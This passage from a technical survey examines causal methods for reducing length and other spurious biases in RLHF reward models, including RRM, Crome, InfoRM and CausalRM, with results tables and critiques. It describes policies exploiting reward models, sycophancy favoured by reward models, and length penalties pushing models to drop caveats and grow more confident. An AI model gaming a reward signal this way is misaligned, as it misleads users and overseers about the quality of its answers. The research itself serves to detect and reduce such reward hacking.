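Most of the changes are improvements, but many are small. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The held-out labels also come from the same confounded process as the training labels, so an adjustment that worked might not raise agreement with them.

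The training also probably does not perform a backdoor adjustment. The formula uses the probability of a label among cases that had each value of u, whereas the algorithm reuses each label with every value of u. Suppose raters judging harmlessness prefer refusing a dangerous request 90% of the time, and raters judging helpfulness would prefer refusing it 30% of the time. With equal weights, the adjusted figure is 60%. If only the first group saw the request, the algorithm trains the policy towards 90% under both descriptions, so the average is also 90%. With unlimited data, it would learn the same preferences as ordinary DPO. The gains may come from training on several versions of each prompt, which could make the policy less sensitive to wording.

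Le and colleagues assume that they have recorded every confounder, and they acknowledge that the adjustment may be incomplete if they haven't.

### Quality that needs length

The main objection to all these methods is that some good answers have to be long. Where length affects completeness, counterfactual invariance itself prevents a reward model from scoring the complete version higher. Veitch and colleagues note that an invariant predictor excludes the part of the text that length affects, even when that part would be useful in every setting.

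When stronger models write answers that are both longer and better, an independence penalty can remove still more information, because it penalises even a score that never rewards length itself. Veitch and colleagues call their procedure "overly conservative" in such cases because it discards more than invariance requires.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) measured the downside of removing length bias, using WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between answers to questions. It compared an ordinary reward model with length balancing, ODIN and the paper's own method, ALBM.

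| | Ordinary | Balancing | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

The extra errors on length-sensitive pairs are hard to interpret because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer, and did not check whether the question needed a long answer. If raters sometimes chose a response merely because it was long, a reward model without that bias should disagree with them more often on those pairs. Some of the extra errors may therefore be successful corrections. Telling these corrections apart from real errors would require experts to judge which response was better.

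ALBM keeps ODIN's separate scores and adds a third output that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

score = quality + w(prompt) · length score

w can then be large for a request to explain something at length and small for a narrow factual question. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's responses in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%, and the rest were ties. ALBM's responses were also shorter on average (228 against 261), so a preference for longer responses by GPT-4o can't explain the result. ODIN's policy won 28% of these comparisons and lost 31%.

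However, the weight w comes from raters' choices, so if raters reward padding on one kind of question, ALBM learns to reward it there too. ALBM resolves the objection for a developer who wants to match raters' preferences, but it doesn't distinguish a legitimate need for length from a habit raters share of rewarding it.

Other replies to the objection use a single correction for all prompts. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a curve to the relation between length and unearned reward, since the bias may not grow by the same amount with each word. With this correction, policies and best-of-N selection improved on several benchmarks. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that reducing length bias did not harm a policy's reasoning or knowledge. These tests may miss the loss of useful detail in an explanation,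 which is what the objection is about.

Fein and colleagues' mathematics problems test for overcorrection more directly. Their correction reduced length bias on these problems without lowering accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested the correction with best-of-N selection and found that it improved results for four of five reward models.

Cruder corrections can make a policy less accurate and more confident. In another experiment, *Reward Bias Substitution* subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token, or word fragment, that a small Llama model produced. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Reward models already tend to favour confident answers, and a length penalty adds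 to the incentive to drop caveats because they take up words. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed had measured the trained policy's confidence.

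## Training on pairs built to break the correlation

A length penalty changes how the reward model learns from the preference data but leaves the data unchanged. Developers can instead change the data by adding pairs in which the artifact does not predict the winner. This imitates an intervention, because the developer decides how the two responses differ, so the factors that usually make good responses long do not determine the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a simple version of this repair when they added unwanted features to losing responses. Other methods change the prompt, one aspect of a response's quality, or its length.

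### Responses paired with the wrong prompt

Liu and colleagues wanted a method that needs no list of artifacts. Their robust reward model, RRM, borrows responses from other prompts. Suppose a rater has compared two responses about descaling a kettle. RRM adds the two responses to a randomly chosen prompt about tax and the two responses to another about sonnets. Six responses make 15 possible pairs, and each pair goes with the kettle prompt. Three rules supply the labels:

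- If both responses belong to the prompt, the rater's choice stands (1 pair).
- If only one belongs to it, that one wins (8 pairs).
- If neither belongs to it, the label is a tie (6 pairs).

For example, three plain sentences about descaling a kettle beat a long tax guide with headings and bold type. The second rule labels even the rejected kettle response as the winner. Liu and colleagues consider this safe because a language model usually wrote that response for the prompt, so it should be acceptable.

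They derive the rules from the two independence relations that their causal graph implies when no arrow runs from the artifact to the label:

- **The artifact is independent of the label given the two texts.** To use this, they keep two responses and change the prompt. The tax guide beats a sonnet under the tax prompt and ties with it under the kettle prompt, although neither text has changed.
- **The artifact is independent of the label given the difference in quality.** To use this, they keep the on-topic winner and swap in different losers, so the artifact difference varies while the label stays the same.

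The added pairs should weaken an artifact because every response wins four of them and loses four. Each response beats four responses taken from other prompts under its own prompt. RRM also places it under two other prompts, where it loses to two on-topic responses each time. Length, emoji and every other property that depends only on the response's text are therefore equally common among winners and losers in the added pairs.

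Most of these pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the added pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability differed from the assigned label by at least 0.2, counting a tie as 0.5. For instance, they kept a tied pair if the ordinary model gave one of the two off-topic responses at least a 70% chance of winning. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so they kept about a third of the pairs they checked.

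The filter upsets the exact balance, probably in a useful direction. If the ordinary model scores long responses too highly, its mistakes will often be pairs in which the shorter response should win. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final training set chosen responses were shorter than rejected ones on average.

### What RRM improved

The table compares RRM with an ordinary reward model, both built on the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the correct response in each pair. The last three rows describe policies that the researchers trained with each reward model and tested on AlpacaEval.

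| | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.61% | 84.15% |
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 33.46% | 52.49% |
| Ordinary win rate | 41.07% | 43.31% |
| Average response, characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, but the ordinary win rate rose by only 2. The RRM policy won about as often as before with much shorter responses, which is an improvement when the judge favours length. ODIN's policy wrote even shorter responses (1,559 characters), but its ordinary win rate was lower, at 37.13%.

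Most of the gain on RewardBench comes from the Chat Hard category. Many Chat Hard items pair a correct response with one written for a similar but different instruction, which is close to the task RRM trains on. The improvement there may therefore come from better use of the prompt, whether or not the model treats artifacts differently.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the drop in reasoning occurred because artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding. The tie rule may also do harm, because it ties a wrong calculation with a correct one when neither answers the question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can likewise tie a safe response with a dangerous one, or make a dangerous response win because it is on topic. They propose filtering such pairs with a separate safety model.

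The tied pairs contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 51.73%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose slightly from 8.31 to 8.44.

In another experiment, the researchers planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, then trained both kinds of reward model. Next they sampled 8 or 64 new responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and selected the response each reward model scored highest. If the phrase had no effect on a model's scores, the selected responses would contain it about as often as the sampled ones. The responses selected by RRM contained the phrase less often than those selected by the ordinary model, and a similar test with an emoji gave the same result. RRM should work best on artifacts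 like these, since they are unrelated to the prompt and no rater ever rewarded them.

### Whether the arrow disappears

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition the stronger conclusion that the graph has no arrow from the artifact to the label if a reward model trains on both the original and added pairs. They argue by contradiction that such an arrow would break the two independence relations, which the added pairs satisfy. But every added pair contains at least one off-topic response, so the added labels give no information about how length should count when both responses answer the prompt.

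Consider a reward model that gives every off-topic response a score of 0 and every on-topic response

10 + quality + 0.5 · length

where quality is never negative and length is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. On-topic responses beat off-topic ones almost every time, and two off-topic responses tie, as the rules require. Between two equally good on-topic responses, the longer one still wins 62% of the time. If the raters had that bias, this reward model fits their choices and all the added labels while keeping the bias intact.

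RRM therefore can't guarantee that the bias disappears. It relies on the network generalising from ignoring length in off-topic responses to ignoring it in on-topic ones. The results above suggest that this can happen, but it isn't reliable. When Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on UltraFeedback alone, the resulting policy wrote longer responses than the ordinary reward model's policy (an average length of 3,774 against 3,572).

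The proposition also changes what "the label" means. In the original graph, the arrow describes how raters judge, but about 70% of the labels in RRM's final training set come from the rules. Adding those labels does not change the raters' habits or past choices.

The method doesn't remove artifacts that depend on the prompt. For example, if a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, one response may agree. A response borrowed from a prompt about tax can't agree or disagree with this claim, so in the added pairs the agreeing response is compared only with off-topic responses and always wins. The added labels therefore don't train the reward model to stop rewarding flattery, and they may even strengthen the link between agreeing and winning.

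### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, adds pairs in which both responses answer the question. For each question in the training data, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that a good answer needs. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time and the chosen answer to worsen one at a time, changing as little else as possible. A further prompt is used to check that only the intended attribute changed. The better version in each pair gets the winning label.

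In the researchers' example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as attributes of an answer. Gemini then makes the answer less accurate by changing the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat to say that they "make the sky brighter". The reward model should score the original answer higher.

Gemini's rewrites are preferred when they improve the original and rejected when they make it worse, so the reward model gains little by learning to recognise Gemini's style.

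Crome also uses tied pairs similar to RRM's, made by placing two answers to the same question under an unrelated question. For example, two summaries of the themes in *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, tie as answers to a programmer's question about two standards for serial connections. The researchers filter the new pairs with the same threshold of 0.2, and the final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

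Write Δ for the gap between the two scores in a pair. The training loss is

loss = sum over pairs with a winner of −log σ(Δ) + λ · sum over tied pairs of −½ (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ))

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's in the first sum, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls the weight of the ties. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1, and 1.55 when they differ by 3, so training pulls the two scores together. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would push tied scores apart and is evidently a misprint.)

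### The theorem and its main assumption

A June 2025 preprint of the work contains a theorem about why changing quality attributes should also protect against artifacts nobody has named, but the later conference version omits it. The idea is that if an edit changes only accuracy, the two responses have the same length, so length can't explain which one wins.

In the theorem, every attribute is either present or absent. The true reward is a weighted sum of k quality attributes and products of two of them, while the learned reward may also use ℓ artifacts. Each of m training pairs changes one quality attribute and holds the others fixed. Srivastava and colleagues show that a standard method for finding sparse solutions then recovers the true weights with an error of at most

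c · W · (4/k + √(8 · log(k + ℓ) / m))

where c is a constant and W is the total size of the true weights, leaving out a few of the largest. The number of artifacts appears only inside a logarithm. With five quality attributes, going from 100 possible artifacts to 10,000 roughly doubles that logarithm, so a moderately larger dataset can make up for it.

The proof assumes that no artifact descends from a quality attribute, so improving an answer never changes its length or format. This is false for length when a better answer has to include more steps, and the preprint mentions that length can change with clarity. In the global warming example, Gemini improved the rejected answer's accuracy by adding an explanation of the greenhouse effect, which made the answer longer. A reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to score longer answers higher.

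Srivastava and colleagues add the tied pairs partly to undo this. The longer version of an answer beats the shorter one under its own question but ties with it under an unrelated question. A reward model can still fit both labels by rewarding length only in on-topic answers, as in the counterexample to RRM. Gemini also makes some answers wordier, and labeling the wordier versions as losers trains against length more directly.

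The theorem also assumes that the developer observes the size of each difference in reward, whereas Crome's labels give only its direction. A reward model can learn from Crome's pairs that accuracy and conciseness are both good, but not how much conciseness to give up for a more accurate answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment showed that a model can learn such tradeoffs only from pairs in which two features conflict, and in Crome those pairs come mainly from the original data.

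Crome requests k = 5 attributes for each question. At that value, the guarantee is uninformative because the bound, with the constant from the proof, is larger than the error from setting every weight to zero. The evidence for Crome therefore comes from its experiments.

### How Crome compares with RRM

All three reward models in the table started from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and were trained on UltraFeedback. The figures are RewardBench accuracies, averaged over three training runs.

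| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90% | 97.12% | 97.54% |
| Chat Hard | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% |
| Average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |

These reward models compare both responses directly. With Bradley-Terry models, which score each response separately, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and it fell behind on Chat Hard (65.83% versus 69.15%). Across both designs and three base models, Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six comparisons, but it lost on Chat in five and on Chat Hard in three.

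On RewardBench 2, a harder successor, Crome scored 63.56% overall and RRM 61.97%. RRM was better at judging whether a response followed precise instructions (37.50% against 31.87%) and at mathematics (66.12% against 61.75%). Crome also did worse than the ordinary reward model in both categories. Crome's lead over RRM on the four original categories also narrowed, to about 1.8 points on average, when both were trained on 20,000 examples from Skywork, a better dataset than UltraFeedback.

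Extra data alone doesn't explain Crome's advantage. When the researchers gave RRM 50% more training examples, its average stayed at about 82.5%.

Ablations that leave out one ingredient at a time help identify what produces Crome's lead over RRM. With pairs that have one changed attribute, but no ties, Crome led RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench. Adding ties under unrelated questions raised the lead to 5.4 points. Nearly all of that increase came from Chat Hard, where Crome went from 7.0 points behind RRM to 0.7 ahead. On reWordBench, which measures how well a reward model handles superficial changes to the text, the ties slightly reduced the lead, from 9.2 points to 8.1.

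These ties seem to teach the reward model to check that a response answers the question. If they mainly taught it to ignore artifacts, we'd expect the opposite pattern. This explanation would also fit the large gain on Chat Hard in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A different kind of tie worked better on reWordBench, where the lead rose to 12.5 points. To make these ties, a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style. Both answers are on topic, so the tie constrains the cases that RRM's rules leave open.

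Crome reduced the preference for length. On RewardBench items where the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the ordinary reward model. Crome's overall accuracy also rose, which suggests that it had not simply learned to favor short responses, since that bias would help on these items but lower accuracy elsewhere. The policy trained with Crome had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 56.2% with RRM and 41.5% with ODIN.

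On WildGuardTest, a set of safety prompts, harmful requests still succeeded more often when best-of-N selection had more responses to choose from. With Crome, the success rate rose from 32.2% when choosing between 2 responses to 39.4% when choosing among 32. With the ordinary reward model, it rose more, from 32.8% to 42.1%.

### Equal content with different length

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) return to a single named artifact, length. Their graph splits a response into its content and its length, which both affect the reward through the text. Because content and length usually change together, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to change one and hold the other fixed.

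They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer response was labeled as preferred. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote about nine versions of the two responses that kept the content but changed the length by adding or removing filler and repetition. It wrote about as many that changed the content, for instance by removing details or substituting other information, but stayed in the same fifth of the length distribution. A small classifier then checked whether each edit had preserved or changed the meaning as intended, and accepted about 99%.

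Suppose a reward model prefers response A, 200 words about descaling a kettle, to a 100-word response B. GPT-4o-mini condenses A to a 100-word version, A′. If the reward model now prefers B to A′, Kim and colleagues call this a flip and conclude that A had won because of its length. They classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flipped, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) met this criterion.

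The researchers then used the flipped comparisons as training data, with B labelled better than A′. They added pairs in which an original response beats a version of the same length with worse content, bringing the total to 412,286 pairs. In these added pairs, unlike in Crome, the edited text always loses, so traces of GPT-4o-mini's editing could become a new artifact.

The table shows the effect of retraining an existing reward model on these pairs, with ODIN for comparison. "Shorter response preferred" is accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs where people chose a clearly shorter response. The win rates are for policies trained with each reward model, measured against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

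| | Original reward model | ODIN | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| Chat Hard | 48.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 51.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| Shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 46.3% | 49.3% |
| Policy's length-controlled win rate | 19.0% | 12.2% | 37.2% |
| Policy's ordinary win rate | 28.5% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| Policy's average response length | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,118 |

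Retraining moved the reward model's accuracy to within three points of 50%, the level expected by chance, in each of the first five rows. Kim and colleagues describe the retrained model's accuracy as more balanced across categories. The model clearly stopped favouring length, but there is no evidence in these rows that it learned to judge content instead.

The RewardBench 2 results don't supply the missing evidence. Kim and colleagues report an average of 25.0% for the original reward model and 27.6% for the retrained one, but the original model's five category scores average 29.3%, which would make it the best of the five reward models they tested. The reported averages for the other four models are consistent with their category scores.

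The policy results are harder to dismiss. The policy trained with the new reward model won more often than the original policy while writing responses about half as long. Brevity alone can't explain this, because ODIN's policy wrote equally short responses and won only 11.3% of its comparisons. Perhaps learning to spot damaged content helps a reward model guide a small policy even if it doesn't raise the model's RewardBench score.

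### Whose judgement defines quality

Building a pair includes deciding which response should win, and raters no longer make most of these decisions. In both RRM and Crome, a rule or a language model assigns about 70% of the final training labels. Kim and colleagues removed the original labels entirely.

Of these methods, RRM takes the least judgment away from raters. Its rules cover only relevance, and few people would prefer an irrelevant response to a relevant one. Raters still decide which of two relevant responses is better, so their shared biases stay in the data.

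Kim and colleagues use another reward model to choose between B and the condensed A′. They identify it only as OpenLLaMA-3B, the name of a general language model. When it prefers B, that preference becomes the correct label for training. Comparing responses of equal length removes length bias from its judgement, but if the model also favours flattery or confident wording, the training labels will reflect those biases too.

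Crome gives a language model the largest role, since it uses Gemini to choose which attributes count as quality. In the global warming example, these include format and conciseness, although Srivastava and colleagues list formatting and length as examples of spurious attributes in their causal graph for Crome. Rewarding a tidy table is reasonable when the user asked for one, but the researchers left that choice to Gemini. When they replaced Gemini's lists with five fixed attributes (emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice), RewardBench accuracy dropped substantially.

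A good reason to trust such labels is that making a response worse on purpose is easier than noticing that it is worse. If Gemini replaces a true statement with a false one and keeps the confident tone, the label is right even though many raters would miss the error, as crowdworkers did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Constructed pairs could therefore correct a bias that every rater shares, which ordinary labels cannot do, however many are collected.

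The argument depends on the edit making the intended change. In the global warming example, the version that Gemini made wordier also contradicts itself about whether cleared land reflects more or less sunlight, but Gemini's own check passed it. The check also covers only whether an attribute improved, not whether that attribute belongs on the list.

To test whether Crome merely copies its language model, Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini directly as a judge on RewardBench. Gemini scored 84.96%, while the reward model trained on its edits scored 87.90%. With a weaker language model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the scores were 82.96% and 85.20%. Both reward models outscored the language models that made their edits, so the training did more than copy them. However, Gemini and Gemma judged without the attribute lists that had guided their editing, which put them at a disadvantage.

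The test with the weaker model also measures how much Crome depends on its teacher. Crome with Gemma 3 still beat RRM on RewardBench (85.15% against 82.53%), but its lead was about half as large as with Gemini, and it lost on Chat Hard (68.75% against 72.04%). A reward model that outscores its teacher can still depend on the teacher's criteria for quality, because it can apply those criteria more consistently than the teacher does, even if they are flawed.

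The original labels and the evaluation also come largely from language models rather than people. GPT-4 produced the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 models judged the AlpacaEval responses and Crome's best-of-N comparisons. If Gemini and GPT-4 share a bias, it can go unnoticed in the original labels, the added pairs and the evaluation. A preference for sycophancy is one candidate, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three language models chose the sycophantic response far more often than people did.

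Crome agreed with held-out UltraFeedback labels slightly less often than the ordinary reward model (74.0% against 74.6%). It may have removed a bias in those labels, or it may have replaced one language model's preferences with another's. Only expert judgments of the disputed pairs could show which.

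## Separating quality from artifacts inside the reward model

A developer who can't name every artifact, and doesn't want a language model to decide which responses should be preferred, can change the network instead of the data. A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. Several methods compress or split the representation so that only part of it reaches the score. Training has to keep quality in that part and artifacts out of it, usually with only the preference labels as a guide.

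### The information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, compress the representation. Write X for the texts, S for the representation and Y for the label. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the label. The second charges for any further information about the texts, and β sets the price. In practice, the encoder gives each number in S a mean and a spread, and a KL term charges for moving them away from 0 and 1. A number that has mean 0 and spread 1 for every response carries no information and costs nothing.

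This should work well against noise. In a simulation, the researchers took labels from a larger "gold" reward model and flipped 25% of them. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model eventually scored worse on the gold model while its score on the ordinary model kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. Random flips favour no feature of the responses, so a representation that stores only what helps prediction is unlikely to memorise them. InfoRM also did well with human labels. On HH-RLHF helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred its policy in 49.0% of comparisons and the policy from an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty in 19.5%.

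Miao and colleagues define spurious features as ones that correlate with the labels but are irrelevant to what people prefer, and they give length bias as an example. But the objective rewards any feature that predicts the label, including these artifacts.

In the earlier worked example, being better added 1.0 to a response's log-odds of winning, being longer added 0.5, and the better response was longer in 80% of pairs. Adding quality to a model that already uses length lowers its average loss by 0.071, while adding length to a model that already uses quality lowers it by only 0.016. A bottleneck that adds a penalty of 0.03 to the loss for each feature it keeps would therefore keep quality and drop length, as intended. If raters instead gave length the weight of 1.0 and quality the weight of 0.5, the same bottleneck would keep length and drop quality. Such a low weight is plausible for factual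 accuracy, since Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that responses which exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the starting policy's responses in the compressed representation, so they penalise that distance during policy training. The penalty can catch repetitive or bizarre text. It seems less suited to catching a policy that merely uses lists twice as often, because the starting policy already wrote many responses with lists.

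### Two parts, one of which sets the score

Yang and colleagues' causal graph divides a reward model's features into causal and non-causal ones, and they build that division into the network. They call the method CausalRM, a name Wang, Pan and colleagues also use for unrelated work on user feedback.

A language model reads the prompt and response and produces a representation h. An encoder turns h into two parts, a causal part c of 128 numbers and a non-causal part n of 512. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in c, so n has no direct route to the score. Training minimises

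preference loss + λ₁ · KL(c) + λ₂ · reconstruction error + λ₃ · KL(n) − λ₄ · adversary's loss

Each term has its own purpose:

- **The preference loss** is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, computed from c. It makes c predict the labels.
- **KL(c)** is InfoRM's bottleneck, applied to c. It discourages c from storing anything that doesn't help prediction.
- **The reconstruction error** measures how badly a small decoder rebuilds h from c and n together. It stops the encoder from simply throwing information away, so what c doesn't store has to go into n.
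- **KL(n)** keeps n from growing without limit.
- **The adversary's loss** measures how badly a second small network, the adversary, predicts the labels from n. The minus sign makes the encoder change n so that these predictions fail.

A **gradient reversal layer** between the encoder and the adversary gives them the opposite updates they need. It passes n to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient that returns to the encoder, so the same training step improves the adversary and makes n less useful to it.

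The table compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, the 2025 version of InfoRM, and GoalRM, which trains the representation to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. "Other data" means datasets the reward model did not train on.

| | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mathematics | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy, mathematics, other data | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
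| Accuracy, dialogue | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy, dialogue, other data | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Policy's correct answers, mathematics | 67.8% | 72.5% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Policy's correct answers, other data | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |

The gains in accuracy are modest but consistent across these averages. InfoRM's collapse in policy training is weak evidence about its mathematical ability, because its policy often left out the box that had to contain the final answer, so the grading program had no answer to grade.

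With the language model Qwen3-Max as judge, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of dialogue comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 12.1%. Its lead over GoalRM's policy was smaller, at 42.3% to 16.1%. CausalRM also won more often than it lost with two other language models as judges, but none of these win rates is adjusted for length.

### Length, a planted phrase and swapped answers

To test whether artifacts still affected the reward, Yang and colleagues sorted correct mathematics solutions into bins by length and computed the average reward in each. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, both of which explicitly target length. For CausalRM without the two-part split, it was 0.14.

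All the solutions were correct, so a perfect measure of correctness would also give a flat line. But the bins mix solutions to different problems, so a flat line, like ODIN's correlations, can hide a length bias within each problem. The ordinary reward model also gave long solutions lower scores, which is the opposite of the bias people usually worry about.

For dialogue, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained each reward model on the altered data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses. The ordinary model's accuracy was 59.2%, which was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data. InfoRM's accuracy fell 4.0 points, to 66.8%, and CausalRM's fell 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

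This result is better than the training objective suggests. If the phrase was inserted independently into each response, it appeared only in the chosen response in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. Picking the response with the phrase, and guessing at random when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time, more often than CausalRM is on clean dialogue data. A model that kept whatever best predicts the labels would give the phrase a reward bonus of ln(0.64/0.04), or about 2.8.

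One possible explanation is that the adversary's reversed corrections also reach the underlying language model, which is also being trained. A feature that is very easy to read from n may then disappear from h, and so from c too. Removing the adversary did lower accuracy on this test to 67.3%. But if this explanation is right, the adversary could just as well erase a sign of quality that is easy to read.

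The most convincing test is to change quality directly. Yang and colleagues took correct solutions, replaced only the final answer with a wrong one, and checked whether the reward fell. They also did the reverse, using 100 pairs per direction from each of seven datasets.

| Share of rewards that moved the right way | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer made wrong | 65.0% | 70.1% | 29.1% | 86.1% |
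| Wrong answer made correct | 63.7% | 70.9% | 27.6% | 86.6% |

CausalRM evidently responds to the answer itself. A reward model could pass the top row just by detecting that the answer no longer follows from the working. But the bottom row has the same mismatch, with a correct answer after working that led to a wrong one, and there the reward usually rises.

### Causing the label and being part of quality

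The mathematics pairs each contain a correct solution and a wrong one, so whatever causes the label also makes a solution good. This isn't true of human preference labels. If raters reward length, a network trained on their labels to separate the label's causes from everything else should classify length as causal, whether or not it improves a response.

If the encoder stores length in n, where the designers want it, CausalRM's loss pushes it towards c, which sets the score. Length predicts the labels, so the adversary can use it, and the reversed corrections drive it out of n. The reconstruction term still favours keeping length somewhere, and c is the only other place. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model instead removed information from the features that determined the reward, which was possible because they had specified what the adversary should detect.

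Yang and colleagues also prove that the causal features are recoverable, up to a change in how the network encodes them. The theorem requires data from several environments, such as datasets that different teams collected, and makes these assumptions:

- Only the spurious features vary between environments, and they have no effect on the reward once the causal features are fixed.
- They vary enough that any event which depends on them is more likely in one environment than in another.
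- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment and contains everything needed to predict the reward.
- The causal features contain nothing beyond what is needed to predict the reward.

Replacing the measured artifact with the environment in Ng and colleagues' argument shows that the learned representation depends only on the causal features. The representation also can't merge two different values of those features. If it did, the merged version would still predict the reward, so the causal features would have contained something unnecessary.

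The theorem's guarantee depends on what "reward" means. In deriving their training objective, Yang and colleagues define it as the preference signal that human rankings induce. If those rankings favour length, then either length is one of the causal features, and the theorem guarantees that the network recovers the raters' bias along with their good judgement, or the first assumption is false and the guarantee does not hold.

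The published method also doesn't enforce the theorem's conditions. Its loss never compares environments, so nothing makes the learned representation stay the same across them. What it can do with length depends on how length came to predict the labels:

| Relation between length and the labels | Can training on the labels remove length? |
|---|---|
| Length is unrelated to them | Yes, because storing it costs more than it gains |
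| Longer responses are often better, and the model measures quality well | Yes, because length adds nothing to the prediction |
| Longer responses are often better, but the model measures quality poorly | Only with data in which that link changes |
| Raters reward length everywhere | No |

Data for the third row could come from environments in which the same range of quality appears with different lengths. Ordinary datasets will seldom meet this condition, because a dataset from a stronger language model probably differs in quality as well as length. Matching the representation across such datasets would therefore remove some information about quality, as independence penalties do.

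A more elaborate representation still has the problem in the last row. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward as a combination of a few hidden factors, and argues that keeping the factors sparse will reduce the weight of systematic biases that persist across a dataset. But a widespread preference for correct answers is also systematic and persistent, and sparsity alone can't separate it from a widespread preference for long ones.

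### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues look for the missing information in the prompt. Someone who reads only a good answer about descaling a kettle can guess roughly what the question was. Three paragraphs of compliments and general remarks on housekeeping make that harder. The researchers turn this idea into a number:

1. They collect four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models.
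2. The language model Llama 3 reads each response, and a sparse autoencoder reduces the result to its 192 strongest features.
3. A decoder learns to predict the prompt's own representation from those features. The four responses share a prompt but differ in style, so the features they have in common are the most useful.
4. The decoder's squared error, s, becomes the measure of how far a response strays from the prompt.

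The decoder then stays fixed while the reward model trains on the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

where k sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen response strays further from the prompt, the expression in the outer brackets is larger, so the loss is smaller and the label changes the reward model less. If it stays closer, the label has more influence.

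Lu and colleagues show where this would end with perfect training. Define f = r + k · s. The loss is then the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for f, so f becomes the ordinary reward, and

r = ordinary reward − k · s

The regularised reward is the ordinary reward minus a penalty that grows with the decoder's error. It keeps any bonus the ordinary reward gives for length, and the penalty offsets that bonus only if padding a response increases the error.

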